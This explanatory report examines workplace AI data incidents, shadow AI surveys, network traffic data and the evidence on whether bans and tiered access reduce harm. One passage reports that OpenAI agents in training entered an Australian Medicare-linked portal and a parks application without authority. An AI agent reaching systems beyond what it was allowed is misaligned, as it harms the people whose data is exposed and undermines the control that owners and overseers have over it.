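Microsoft fixed the fault. Office365ITPros also advises customers to hide sensitive SharePoint sites from Copilot. This is sensible but would not have protected these emails, because they were in Outlook. Customers could catch a similar fault by keeping a harmless labelled email in each folder and asking Copilot about it after every major update.

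### A former doctor's notetaker at a hospital meeting

In Ontario, Canada, an AI transcription tool called Otter.ai attended a hospital meeting on behalf of a doctor who had left the hospital more than a year earlier. The hospital had not approved the tool. Hospital policy required doctors to use their work email addresses for the meeting group. The doctor had completed privacy training in 2021 and 2022, but neither course covered AI.

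The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes how a doctor used his personal email address to join a group for hepatology rounds, where doctors discuss patients with liver disease. The organiser did not remove him from the invitation when he left in June 2023. In September 2024, he installed Otter.ai on his own device, and the tool found the invitation in his personal calendar.

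On 23 September, a doctor's AI transcription tool joined an online meeting without notice and recorded a discussion of seven patients. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* describes the tool as the doctor's AI agent, which attended the meeting although he did not.

The hospital found out because Otter.ai emailed people on the invitation a summary with access to the full transcript. The documents included the patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital, so some of them may also have stayed on the invitation too long. The hospital notified the patients and the commissioner on 17 December, 12 weeks after the meeting, by which time two of the patients had died.

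The letter reports no misuse of the information, but it also does not confirm that Otter.ai deleted it. The hospital told the doctor to request deletion, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office said the hospital should have asked Otter.ai directly, because the hospital was responsible for the patients' information. Other organisations could include direct deletion requests in their breach procedures, since the person who caused a leak may be uncooperative or hard to find.

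The hospital blocked Otter.ai and similar tools on its premises, rewrote its policy and training, and told staff to check each meeting's participant list for unapproved AI tools. The block would probably not have prevented this breach, because the account and device belonged to someone outside the hospital. Two of the office's recommendations address the cause more directly: auditing how the hospital removes access when people leave, and using a virtual lobby for every meeting about patients, where the host must approve each participant before they join.

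### Tools with too much reach

A tool can have too much access even if no data leaks. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* tells staff to make sure only people who need personal data can open it. Patient Safety Learning's *Copilot has arrived in the NHS* includes a first-hand account by a patient safety manager who was alarmed to find that Copilot could access confidential files. Many staff learned of the rollout only after they had access, and the manager found the official advice vague and thought it shifted the risk onto users.

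In this case the user noticed the problem, and the account describes no disclosure. The case led to wide discussion on LinkedIn and calls for clearer rules and national coordination, but there is no sign yet that anyone corrected the permissions. They may not all have been wrong. A patient safety manager needs some confidential files, so she may have been entitled to everything Copilot found, in which case its permission filter was working properly. Otherwise, somebody had shared the files too widely. NHS England's instruction is also demanding for individual staff, because someone who can open a badly shared folder often has no power to change who else can.

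A more serious case involved agents that OpenAI was training. Outsiders may not enter a government system without authority, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026), an agent also entered a New South Wales parks service application that held historical fire information.

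Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI discovered the breaches in August but did not tell the Australian authorities until September, when it used a general email address. The state learned about the parks application only on 1 October. The next day it said that investigators had found no unauthorised access to personal information there.

OpenAI said the breaches happened during internal training. This suggests that its agents could reach live websites when a closed copy might have been enough, although some training may need the real internet. Only limits set by OpenAI or the websites' own security could have prevented the breaches, because no Australian agency had approved or deployed the agents, and the agencies' tiers for staff did not apply to them.

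After the Medicare portal breach, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the government's response in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. Australia may also require AI companies to report such breaches under laws planned for 2027 (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026).

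### Sorting the cases by cause

The causes overlap, so the table separates the main one from others that probably contributed.

| Case | Main cause | Other likely causes | Who or what noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Exception granted | Rule ignored, if the exception excluded these files | Security sensors |
| NSW Reconstruction Authority | Rule ignored | Permission too wide, because a temporary worker could export the file | IT monitoring |
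| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Control broken | None known | Customers |
| Ontario hospital | Permission too wide | Rule ignored on email addresses; no AI rule in the doctor's training | People who received the summary |
| NHS Copilot user | Permission too wide, if she should not have had the files | Vague rules | The user |
| OpenAI's agents | Permission too wide, probably | Not clear | OpenAI, about two months later |

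In four of the six cases, someone could probably have narrowed access in advance without new AI technology. The New South Wales authority could have limited exports, and the Ontario hospital could have removed a former doctor from a calendar invitation. Copilot is the clearest exception, because its customers had set the right rule and depended on Microsoft's software to apply it.

None of the cases was caused mainly by a missing rule, but that does not mean missing rules are rare. If an organisation has no rule about AI, a worker who pastes a contract into a chatbot has not violated anything, so there may be no alert and nothing to report. The Ontario case comes closest to a failure caused by a missing rule, and it became public because a health privacy law applied whether or not the hospital's training mentioned AI.

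### Why the cases that surface are unusual

CISA and the New South Wales authority each discovered their case by monitoring systems they controlled. The hospital learned of the recording because Otter.ai emailed a summary of it, and might never have found out if the summary had gone only to the doctor.

The number of public cases depends on detection and disclosure as well as on how often people break the rules:

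public cases = violations × share detected × share of those disclosed

Suppose staff commit 100 violations on monitored work computers and 100 on their own phones. The employer detects 40% of the violations on work computers and 1% of those on phones, and discloses half of what it detects. The public would then hear of 20 cases from work computers and, on average, half a case from phones. Work computers would look 40 times as dangerous, although staff broke the rules equally often on both. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

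Disclosure is uneven too. Privacy laws led the New South Wales authority and the Ontario hospital to report their breaches to regulators, whereas the CISA case emerged because officials spoke to a journalist about the head of their agency. A private firm whose engineer pastes a secret design into an AI tool may have no duty to tell anyone and good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Public bodies and personal data are therefore probably overrepresented among known cases, so counting those cases can't establish which cause is most common. Counts are also a poor way to compare employers, because an employer that starts monitoring AI use will probably record more incidents even if its staff behave as before.

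## Do restrictions push staff towards unmonitored AI tools?

Restrictions probably push some staff towards unmonitored tools, but they also lead others to use AI less. There is better evidence for the second effect.

Much of the debate conflates the claim that shadow AI is common, which surveys can test, with the claim that restrictions cause it (displacement). An employee may use an unapproved chatbot because she has it at home, or because her employer never approved any AI tool. In neither case has a restriction caused her to use it.

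A ban can also increase the number of shadow AI users without displacing anyone to another channel, such as a private phone. Suppose 30 of a firm's 100 employees use ChatGPT with permission. The firm withdraws permission, 20 of them stop, and 10 carry on as before. The number of shadow AI users has risen from zero to 10, although the total number of users has fallen by two-thirds and nobody has switched channels.

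### How common is shadow AI?

Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* gives the best-known figure: 71% of UK employees have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited this figure in a post on 7 September 2026 as a sign that shadow AI is widespread.

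Other surveys give very different results. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports figures from a Thomson Reuters survey of professionals. Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed American health workers, and *Lurking in the shadows* (Journal of Accountancy) describes a survey of American employees by the news site Cybernews.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
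| Microsoft, October 2025 | 2,003 UK employees | Have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
| The same | The same | Do so every week | 51% |
| Cybernews | More than 1,000 US employees | Use AI tools their company has not formally approved | 59% |
| Thomson Reuters, 2026 | Professionals across industries | Use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned | 34% |
| The same | Government professionals only | The same | 27% |
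| Wolters Kluwer, December 2025 | 518 US health professionals and administrators | Have used an unauthorised AI tool | Nearly 20% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Random samples of these sizes would have a margin of error of about two percentage points for Microsoft and between three and four for Wolters Kluwer.

The time period explains part of the difference. Microsoft's 71% includes people who tried a chatbot only once. In the same survey, the figure for weekly use is 20 points lower.

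Wording probably affects survey answers too. If an employer has no AI policy, one employee may call ChatGPT "unapproved" because nobody approved it, while another may say she has never used an "unauthorised" tool because nobody forbade it. Staff may also be less willing to admit to breaking a rule when patient records or public duties are involved.

The surveys also cover different people. Half of Wolters Kluwer's respondents were hospital administrators and half provided care, while Microsoft's came from many kinds of work. The most useful comparison is therefore within the Thomson Reuters survey, where the figure for government professionals was seven points lower than for professionals in general. Even that gap is uncertain, because Butler gives neither the sample size nor the exact question.

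In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 40% of respondents had encountered an unauthorised tool at work, twice the share who said they had used one. Several colleagues can notice the same person's chatbot, so the gap doesn't show that half the users were hiding their use. One in ten respondents said they had used an unauthorised tool in direct patient care, where the risk is greatest.

Microsoft, Thomson Reuters and Wolters Kluwer all sell professional AI products that employers could approve instead, so they benefit if their surveys make shadow AI look like a serious problem. Still, the lowest figure is close to one in five, from a sector with strict privacy law. The first claim holds, though no single percentage describes employees in general.

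In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers said they too used shadow AI at work. Some of the people who approve the restrictions evidently work around them or have never thought the rules applied to them.

### What staff say about their reasons

In Microsoft's survey, 41% said they used consumer tools because they were familiar with them from their personal lives, and 28% said their company didn't provide an approved option. Half of Wolters Kluwer's respondents cited a need for faster workflows. Among those who provided care, curiosity was a slightly more common reason than better functionality.

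Staff would use shadow AI out of habit and curiosity even in a firm that blocked nothing. The 28% come closer to supporting the displacement claim, but failing to provide a tool is different from restricting one. A firm that neither provides nor blocks AI tools may have a lot of shadow AI, none of it caused by restrictions.

The two problems can combine, because a block leaves staff with fewer permitted choices if they have no approved tool. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). Digiworld's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* reports that 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if the company had approved no alternative. Some people who hold this opinion may never act on it.

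The NCSC similarly attributes shadow AI to approved tools that don't meet staff needs and policies that are unclear or too restrictive, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*. The text quoted in ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* predicts that employees will keep adopting new services "where cybersecurity policies cannot meet business needs". NCSC's earlier *Shadow IT* gives similar reasons for the use of unapproved technology in general, such as too little storage, no way to share data with an outside party, and a slow process for requesting new services.

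Long experience with unapproved software makes this account plausible, but it is expert judgement. The one statistic the NCSC reportedly cited measures how common shadow AI is, not why it happens. Butler also writes that outright bans tend to push AI use further out of view, but she gives no data on any ban. She still recommends network controls and lists of permitted applications, provided that staff also get approved tools that meet their needs.

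### What network traffic shows

Netskope measures traffic, so its data don't depend on what staff remember or are willing to report. In the year to October 2025, the share of AI users who used personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47%, while the share using accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. By July 2026, 44% used personal apps, including those who also used managed accounts. The table separates the groups. Its first two columns are calculated from Netskope's totals, and one of them doesn't add up to 100% because of rounding.

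| AI users who used | Late 2024 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal apps only | 74% | 38% | 30% |
| Both | 4% | 9% | 14% |
| Managed apps only | 21% | 53% | 56% |

It would be easy to conclude that people gave up their personal accounts once employers offered managed ones. Some surely did, but the figures don't require it, because the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled during the first year. Take an organisation that began with 100 AI users and ended with 300, and apply Netskope's shares:

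personal app users before = 100 × 0.78 = 78

personal app users after = 300 × 0.47 = 141

The share fell by 31 points while the number of people using personal apps rose by about 80%. Much of the change in share could have come from new users who started on a managed account. (The calculation assumes that the overall shares apply to an average organisation, which may be wrong in detail.)

Personal use stopped declining around March 2026 and then rose slightly. Netskope concludes that shadow AI will persist, and that organisations have chosen to put controls on personal apps instead of moving everyone to managed ones.

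The growth in people who use both managed and personal apps is harder to explain by a shortage of approved tools. In July 2026, one in five users of managed apps also used a personal one (14 of 70), up from about one in seven in October 2025 (9 of 62). In its earlier report, Netskope took the overlap to mean that managed tools still lacked some of the convenience or features that users wanted. Some of the overlap may be harmless, since an employee who plans a holiday in her own ChatGPT account on a work laptop would presumably count as a personal user.

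Netskope also has evidence that seems to count against displacement. It reports that 90% of organisations block at least some AI apps, and that the average organisation actively blocks 10. A block counts as active only if it has stopped somebody who tried to use the app. The most frequently blocked apps were ZeroGPT, which checks whether AI wrote a text, and DeepSeek.

Netskope concludes that blocking apps has generally been very effective. Over the year, the number of apps it tracked grew fivefold, from 317 to more than 1,600, but the average organisation went from using six to using eight. If blocked users were switching to other apps, that average should have risen more as new ones appeared. In the top 1% of organisations, where Netskope says controls are looser, the number in use rose from 47 to 89.

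That claim is reasonable about how many apps reach the network, but it is weaker evidence about where blocked users go. Few employees may have wanted most of the 1,600 apps, whether or not they were blocked. An employee who can't open DeepSeek may also switch to a personal ChatGPT account, which doesn't add to the count if a colleague already has one. Netskope compares organisations and years, and doesn't follow the same people before and after a block.

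The largest gap is the private phone, because its mobile traffic bypasses the gateway. Suppose a firm blocks an app that 100 employees use and offers them a managed assistant. Here are two things that might happen:

| After the block | Stop using AI at work | Move to the managed assistant | Move to a private phone | What the gateway records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little displacement | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 managed users, none on the blocked app |
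| Heavy displacement | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 managed users, none on the blocked app |

The gateway's record would be identical in both cases, so the firm's security team would see a successful block either way. In the second case, however, 40 people would be photographing or retyping work into a tool that nobody at the firm can inspect. Traffic data can therefore show that a block closed one channel, but a low count of personal apps can't rule out that staff have switched to devices outside the network.

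### Italy's month without ChatGPT

A sudden ban is closer to an experiment, because researchers can compare the people it affects with similar people elsewhere. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned on 28 April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked for signs that Italians were getting around the ban. They studied Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. They also counted users of Tor, free software that hides where a connection comes from. They used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without the ban.

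On the first working day after the ban, Italian interest in VPNs was 52 points higher than expected on Google's search index, and it averaged about 21 points higher over the week. The index measures searches relative to a country's other searches, not the share of people searching. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by roughly 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

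This is good evidence that a ban can quickly cause people to look for a way round it. It doesn't show how many succeeded or whether they wanted ChatGPT for work. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their own devices and networks, so they think people may have used these tools mainly on private devices and at home. If some of that use was for work, the ban moved it to where an employer can't see it.

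The effect on work is less clear. The researchers followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and three other countries. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian output in the first four working days of the ban. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two days. Total output may have stayed flat because programmers got round the ban, because they switched to GitHub Copilot, which still worked, or because ChatGPT hadn't been helping them much.

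An earlier version of the study, still in circulation, has a more dramatic result. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two business days, which they attributed to time spent getting round the ban. They measured output by releases, meaning finished versions of software. Developers with an employer or other affiliation made a release on only about 2.4% of days, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity showed no systematic change even then. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50% figure should not be used as a current estimate.

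*Beyond Code* (2025) examines the same ban with a larger group, 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, over 16 weeks. After the ban ended, Italian developers started 9.9% more projects. The study's model compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, when ChatGPT was also available, so restored access alone can't explain the rise. Publicity from the ban may have attracted new users. The rise therefore doesn't show that the ban held people back or that workarounds fell short of normal access.

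### Researchers in countries without access

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China and Russia. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether scientists there used it anyway. They trained software to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and applied it to the abstracts of preprints, papers that scientists post before journals publish them.

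By August 2023 the software detected ChatGPT use in about 12.6% of preprints, and the rate was higher in countries without legal access. This gap appeared before the first major Chinese alternative opened to the public, so legal local chatbots don't explain it. Because scientists who write in a second language may have more use for a tool that polishes English, Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still higher in those with restrictions.

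The finding shows that a restriction can fail badly, but it does not show that the restriction increased use. More than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the comparison is largely between China and everywhere else, which differ in many ways besides access to ChatGPT. The restriction also came from a supplier and from governments, whereas an employer can offer its own assistant, train staff to use it and discipline those who break the rules.

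### What happens when employers encourage AI

Two large Danish surveys are more relevant to the choices an employer makes. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) reports a survey from late 2023 and early 2024 of 18,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect. Of these workers, 41% had used ChatGPT for work. Among those who thought it could halve the time a task took, only about 23% planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks.

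Workers named employer restrictions and a need for training as the main barriers to using ChatGPT. Men were more likely than women to say they avoided it because of employer restrictions or confidentiality concerns, according to Chicago Booth, Humlum's business school. Use was lowest, at around 18%, in occupations that handle sensitive information, such as accounting and financial advising.

These answers are direct evidence that some people wanted to use the tool but didn't because their employer restricted it. The researchers also told a random group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them, but this didn't change how much they used it. Knowing about the benefits was evidently not enough to overcome the barriers. However, people who ignored the rule had less reason to mention it when asked about barriers, so the question mostly identifies those who were held back.

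By late 2024, outright bans had become rare in these occupations. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that employers explicitly encouraged about 43% of workers to use chatbots, allowed another 21% and prohibited about 6%. A later version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), uses answers from 25,000 workers to distinguish three kinds of employer support.

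| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot for work |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% |
| Provided an enterprise chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use followed the same pattern, at 7% with no support and 28% with all three.

Total use more than doubles across the rows, whereas it would be about the same in each if employer policy only changed which channel people used. If the two extreme groups were otherwise alike, then of every 93 workers who would have used a chatbot with full support, 41 used one without it and 52 did not. On that assumption, withholding support led more people to go without a chatbot than to find one themselves. The difference is larger for daily use, which only seven of every 28 daily users would have continued without support.

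Employers have more reason to encourage AI where it is useful, so workers who are encouraged to use it may differ from those who aren't. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers in the same occupation and found that differences in tasks and in firms' size, age and productivity didn't explain the pattern, but they still describe it as an association. Workers may also hide use that their employer disapproves of, which would exaggerate the gap.

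A more basic limit is that employers in the first row had offered no support, but most had not necessarily banned anything. The survey also counted all chatbot use, approved or not, so the 41% includes people whose employers were content for them to use ChatGPT. The figure is best read as a rough upper limit on shadow AI in those workplaces, and as evidence that a lack of support reduces use without ending it.

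### Testing the Australian government's claim

The Digital Transformation Agency says in its guidance that restrictive policies drive staff to tools their employer doesn't oversee. There is good evidence that this is true of some staff. Many Italians looked for workarounds within days, and in Denmark about two in five workers had used chatbots at work with no support from their employer.

Restrictions don't push all staff towards unmonitored AI tools, because some staff comply. Danish workers named restrictions as a reason for not using ChatGPT at all. Similarly, staff at Australia's Attorney-General's Department reportedly lost interest when they could use AI only with public information. An employer worried that its restriction will push staff towards unmonitored tools may therefore instead be missing out on useful work that staff could do with AI.

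The claim also treats all restrictions as alike. A block on DeepSeek matters little to an employee who has a good managed assistant. She has a much stronger reason to use AI on her phone if every AI tool is blocked, or if the managed assistant may not see the documents she works on. The approved tool therefore needs permission to handle data as sensitive as her work requires. Even then, the growing number of Netskope users with both kinds of account suggests that some personal use will remain. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, told organisations that they "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools", and the agency advises them to reduce shadow AI without expecting to eliminate it.

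Relaxing a rule can also make shadow AI disappear simply by reclassifying it as approved use. An Australian official who pasted a routine unpublished draft into ChatGPT before October 2025 may have been breaking her department's rules, but the same act may now be allowed. The same supplier still receives the same text. Her department gains oversight only if it also logs the visit, gives her an account it controls, or learns from her how she uses the tool.

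A department that is about to lift or impose a block could test the claim on its own staff. It would change the rule for randomly chosen teams a few months before the others and compare AI use in the two groups. It could measure use on office computers from its network logs, but it would have to ask staff about use on their private phones, in a way that lets them answer honestly.

One established method is to give half the staff a list of four harmless activities and ask only how many they have done in the past month. The other half get the same list plus "used AI for work on my own phone". If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, about 30% of staff have used AI that way, and no individual has had to admit it. Comparing that percentage between teams with the block and teams without it would estimate how much AI use the block moved to phones. The method is precise only with large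 groups, so it would suit a national department better than a small office.

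## Does tiering reduce harm?

Tiering probably prevents some harm, but nobody has measured how much. The best-known figures either count broken rules or compare organisations that have all suffered a breach, so they can't show what would have happened without tiers.

### Why broken rules are only a proxy

An AI tool can cause several kinds of harm. In a disclosure, somebody reads information they had no right to see. They may then misuse it, for example by opening a bank account in a customer's name. The organisation may have to pay for investigations and fines, and may lose business. A person may also be injured, for example if a patient gets the wrong dose. One kind of harm often occurs without the others. After the contractor in New South Wales uploaded the flood victims' spreadsheet, the investigation took months, but nobody has found evidence that the data was misused.

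Violations are easier to count than harm, but a firm can lower the count by relaxing its rules, as with shadow AI. The count also excludes harm that occurs without a violation, such as when an assistant combines several harmless files into a sensitive answer.

Counting violations also gives very different events the same weight. Lagonsin (2026), in *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging*, reports that regulated data and source code each made up 35% of upstream violations, intellectual property 20%, and passwords and keys 10%. A thief can use a leaked password within minutes, but the firm can change it, which isn't possible with a patient's diagnosis. Netskope also defines an upstream violation as an attempt to send data, so the count presumably includes blocked uploads, where the tier worked, as well as successful ones.

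### IBM's study of breached organisations

IBM, which sells security products, publishes a yearly study of organisations that have had a data breach. The Ponemon Institute does the research, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026).

About one in five had an AI-related breach, which IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) defines as an attack on AI models or applications. Of these organisations, 92% lacked proper AI access controls. Of all the organisations in the study, only 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data. As odds, the comparison looks dramatic:

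odds of lacking controls, AI-related breach = 92 / 8 = 11.5

odds of lacking controls, all organisations = 60 / 40 = 1.5

The odds of lacking controls are nearly eight times as high among organisations with an AI-related breach as among all 602 organisations. The 602 include those with a breach, so removing them widens the gap. About 126 organisations had an AI-related breach, and 116 of them lacked controls. Of the other 476, 245 lacked controls, which gives odds of about 1.1.

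The two percentages may not measure the same thing, so they aren't strong evidence for access controls. A firm that requires a password for its assistant but lets every employee see everything might report both that it uses access controls and that it lacks proper ones. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), an edited reprint of the ComplexDiscovery article, includes role-based access and multifactor authentication among proper controls. Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, helps keep impostors out but doesn't limit which files a genuine employee can see.

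The organisations also answered after their breaches, which gave them good reason to conclude that their AI systems' controls weren't proper. The equivalent figure in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was 97%. Figures this high could mean that weak controls caused almost every attack, or that people judged their controls to be weak because an attack had succeeded.

The study's most serious limitation is that it includes no organisations that avoided a breach. An invented example shows how this can mislead:

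| | 1,000 firms with AI access controls | 1,000 firms without |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related breach | 50 | 50 |
| Other breach only | 150 | 50 |
| No breach | 800 | 900 |
| AI-related share of breached firms | 25% | 50% |

The controls have no effect here, since 5% of firms have an AI-related breach whether or not they use them. But the firms with controls are larger and attract more attacks of other kinds, so a study of breached firms alone would find AI-related breaches twice as common among those without controls.

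Well-run firms also tend to do many things well. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security controls, reports that 69% of ransomware victims with multifactor authentication paid to unlock their files, compared with 81% of those without it. Multifactor authentication doesn't obviously help anyone restore locked files, so the review suggests that it may be a sign of better security overall. The same could be true of AI access controls.

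Even a sound version of IBM's comparison would provide little evidence about ceilings, because it concerns attacks on an organisation's AI systems rather than employees pasting contracts into the wrong chatbot. These attacks often come through connected software or badly configured cloud services.

### Why shadow AI incidents doubled

IBM's figures on shadow AI are more directly relevant. In 2025, 20% of the breached organisations reported a security incident involving shadow AI, and in 2026, 43% did. Another 11% were unsure in 2025. Even if all of them had had an incident, the 2025 total would have been 31%, so uncertainty doesn't explain the whole rise.

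However, IBM studies different organisations each year and doesn't choose them at random. Some of the increase could come from who took part, or from wider awareness of the term "shadow AI". There is some evidence against the idea that firms simply looked harder, because the share reporting regular audits for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%. (In 2025 that figure covered only organisations with an AI policy.)

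The growth in AI use probably explains part of the rise. In Netskope's data, the share of staff using AI each week grew by about three-quarters over a similar period. If the risk of an incident had grown in proportion, it would have risen from 20% to roughly a third. The comparison is crude because it involves two different groups of organisations, but it suggests that incidents could rise considerably even if staff were as careful as before.

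Detected shadow AI also increased in Verizon's 2026 breach report. It was the third most common non-malicious insider action detected, and its share had quadrupled in a year, according to National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). These figures count detected actions, whether or not they caused harm.

ComplexDiscovery reports that 49% of the shadow AI incidents in IBM's 2026 study caused data loss or compromise, and that the organisation paid a regulatory fine in about one in five. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The gap was smaller in 2025, when the averages were $4.63 million and $4.44 million. The better-known 2025 figure of $670,000 is the difference in average breach cost between organisations with a lot of shadow AI and those with little or none. These differences don't show how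 much shadow AI itself adds to the cost of a breach, because large firms may well have both more shadow AI and more expensive breaches.

IBM's cost figures are also extrapolated from interviews, not taken from financial records, and they describe fairly large breaches. The 2025 edition covered breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records, so the New South Wales spreadsheet would have been too small to include if each of the 2,031 people counted as one record. Multiplying IBM's average by the number of times staff paste something into a chatbot would therefore give a meaningless total.

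The published results don't test tiering directly, because they don't compare shadow AI incidents in organisations with and without tiers. An organisation with a policy also may not enforce it.

### More violations, but fewer per prompt

Over the year to July 2026, violations in Netskope's data rose, but the number of prompts rose faster.

| Typical organisation, per week | A year earlier | July 2026 | Change |
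|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,498 | 4,731 | +216% |
| Upstream violations | 44 | 69 | +57% |
| Downstream violations | 12 | 31 | +158% |
| Upstream violations per 1,000 prompts | 29.4 | 14.6 | −50% |
| Downstream violations per 1,000 prompts | 8.0 | 6.6 | −18% |

The previous report shows a similar pattern. Prompts rose sixfold to more than 18,000 a month, according to TechRadar's *Average organization now reporting over 200 GenAI-related data policy violations each month* (2026). Violations more than doubled to 223 a month, according to BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025*.

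Netskope attributes the growth in prompts mainly to agents, so a fall in incidents per prompt does not necessarily mean that AI use has become safer, even though more staff now use managed tools. A programmer who once asked a chatbot one question may now start a coding agent that sends 50 prompts to finish the same job. All 50 count toward the total number of prompts, although the programmer has made only one decision about what to share.

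Suppose people caused all the upstream violations in both years and sent all the prompts in the first year. If they sent 2,349 of the 4,731 prompts in July 2026, or about half, their violation rate stayed the same. If they sent only 1,498, as many as the year before, their rate rose from 29 to 46 per 1,000 prompts. Agents can also cause violations, and Netskope doesn't publish separate figures for people and agents.

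The recorded rate may also have fallen because the software caught a smaller share of violations. If it had caught 60% of upstream violations in the first year and 30% in the second, the true rate would have been about 49 per 1,000 in both years. Detection could easily have changed, because AI use has spread to places that a gateway monitors poorly, including models that run on an employee's own computer. Staff may also hide their use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a global survey of 48,000 people in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI. However, if customers have started inspecting more traffic, detection could have improved, and the true rate would then have fallen more than the recorded rate.

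The rates also may not describe any real organisation, because Netskope's charts show medians, and the organisation with the median number of violations may not be the one with the median number of prompts.

The total number of violations matters at least as much for harm as the rate per prompt. If each upstream violation was equally likely to cause harm in both years, the typical organisation's expected weekly harm from them rose by 57%, even though the rate per prompt halved. In the quarter of organisations with the most downstream violations, the number rose from at least 72 a week to at least 206. Netskope rates downstream violations as low to moderate in severity, depending on the data and how many people can see it.

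### When does a ban expose less than an approved tool?

A simple model can show what an organisation would need to know to choose between a ban and an approved tool. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Take a set of tasks for which staff would like to use AI, and define:

- **s**, the share of tasks for which staff still use unapproved tools when the firm provides an approved one;
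- **d**, the displaced share, meaning the share that ends up in unapproved tools under a ban;
- **La** and **Lu**, the expected losses per task in approved and unapproved tools, which are the chance of harm multiplied by its cost.

If tasks done without AI cause no such loss, the average loss per task is:

with an approved tool: s × Lu + (1 − s) × La

with a ban: d × Lu

The ban exposes less only if:

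d < s + (1 − s) × (La / Lu)

If staff still use unapproved tools for a fifth of tasks (s = 0.2) and the approved tool is ten times safer (La/Lu = 0.1), the threshold is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The ban therefore loses its advantage once it raises unapproved use from 20 to 28 tasks in every 100.

| | Approved tool 100 times safer | 10 times safer | Twice as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 10% | 11% | 19% | 55% |
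| s = 20% | 21% | 28% | 60% |
| s = 40% | 41% | 46% | 70% |

A ban results in less harm than offering a very safe approved tool only if it leads to barely more unapproved use. If the approved tool is only a little safer than the unapproved ones, a ban can result in less harm even when many people ignore it.

The available evidence doesn't show whether a real ban would fall above or below 28%. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, chatbot use without employer support was about 44% of its level with full support, and daily use was about 25% of its level with full support, but those figures count people, not tasks, and don't measure the effect of a ban. Nobody has published a good estimate of La/Lu.

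The model also assumes that an unapproved task is equally risky with or without a ban. If a ban moves people from a monitored laptop to a private phone, a leak may go unnoticed for longer. Doubling the loss per unapproved task under the ban would halve the threshold to 14%. But people who know they are breaking a rule might share less.

A ban also has a cost in work forgone. Let V be the value of AI help on one task, and assume that approved and unapproved tools help equally. The ban then loses (1 − d) × V, and the condition becomes:

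d < (s × Lu + (1 − s) × La − V) / (Lu − V)

This holds as long as Lu is greater than V. If Lu is £10, La is £1 and V is £2, the threshold falls from 28% to 10%. Once V reaches £2.80, the average loss per task with the approved tool, the ban has no advantage even if everybody obeys it. An employee paid £30 an hour earns £2.80 in less than six minutes.

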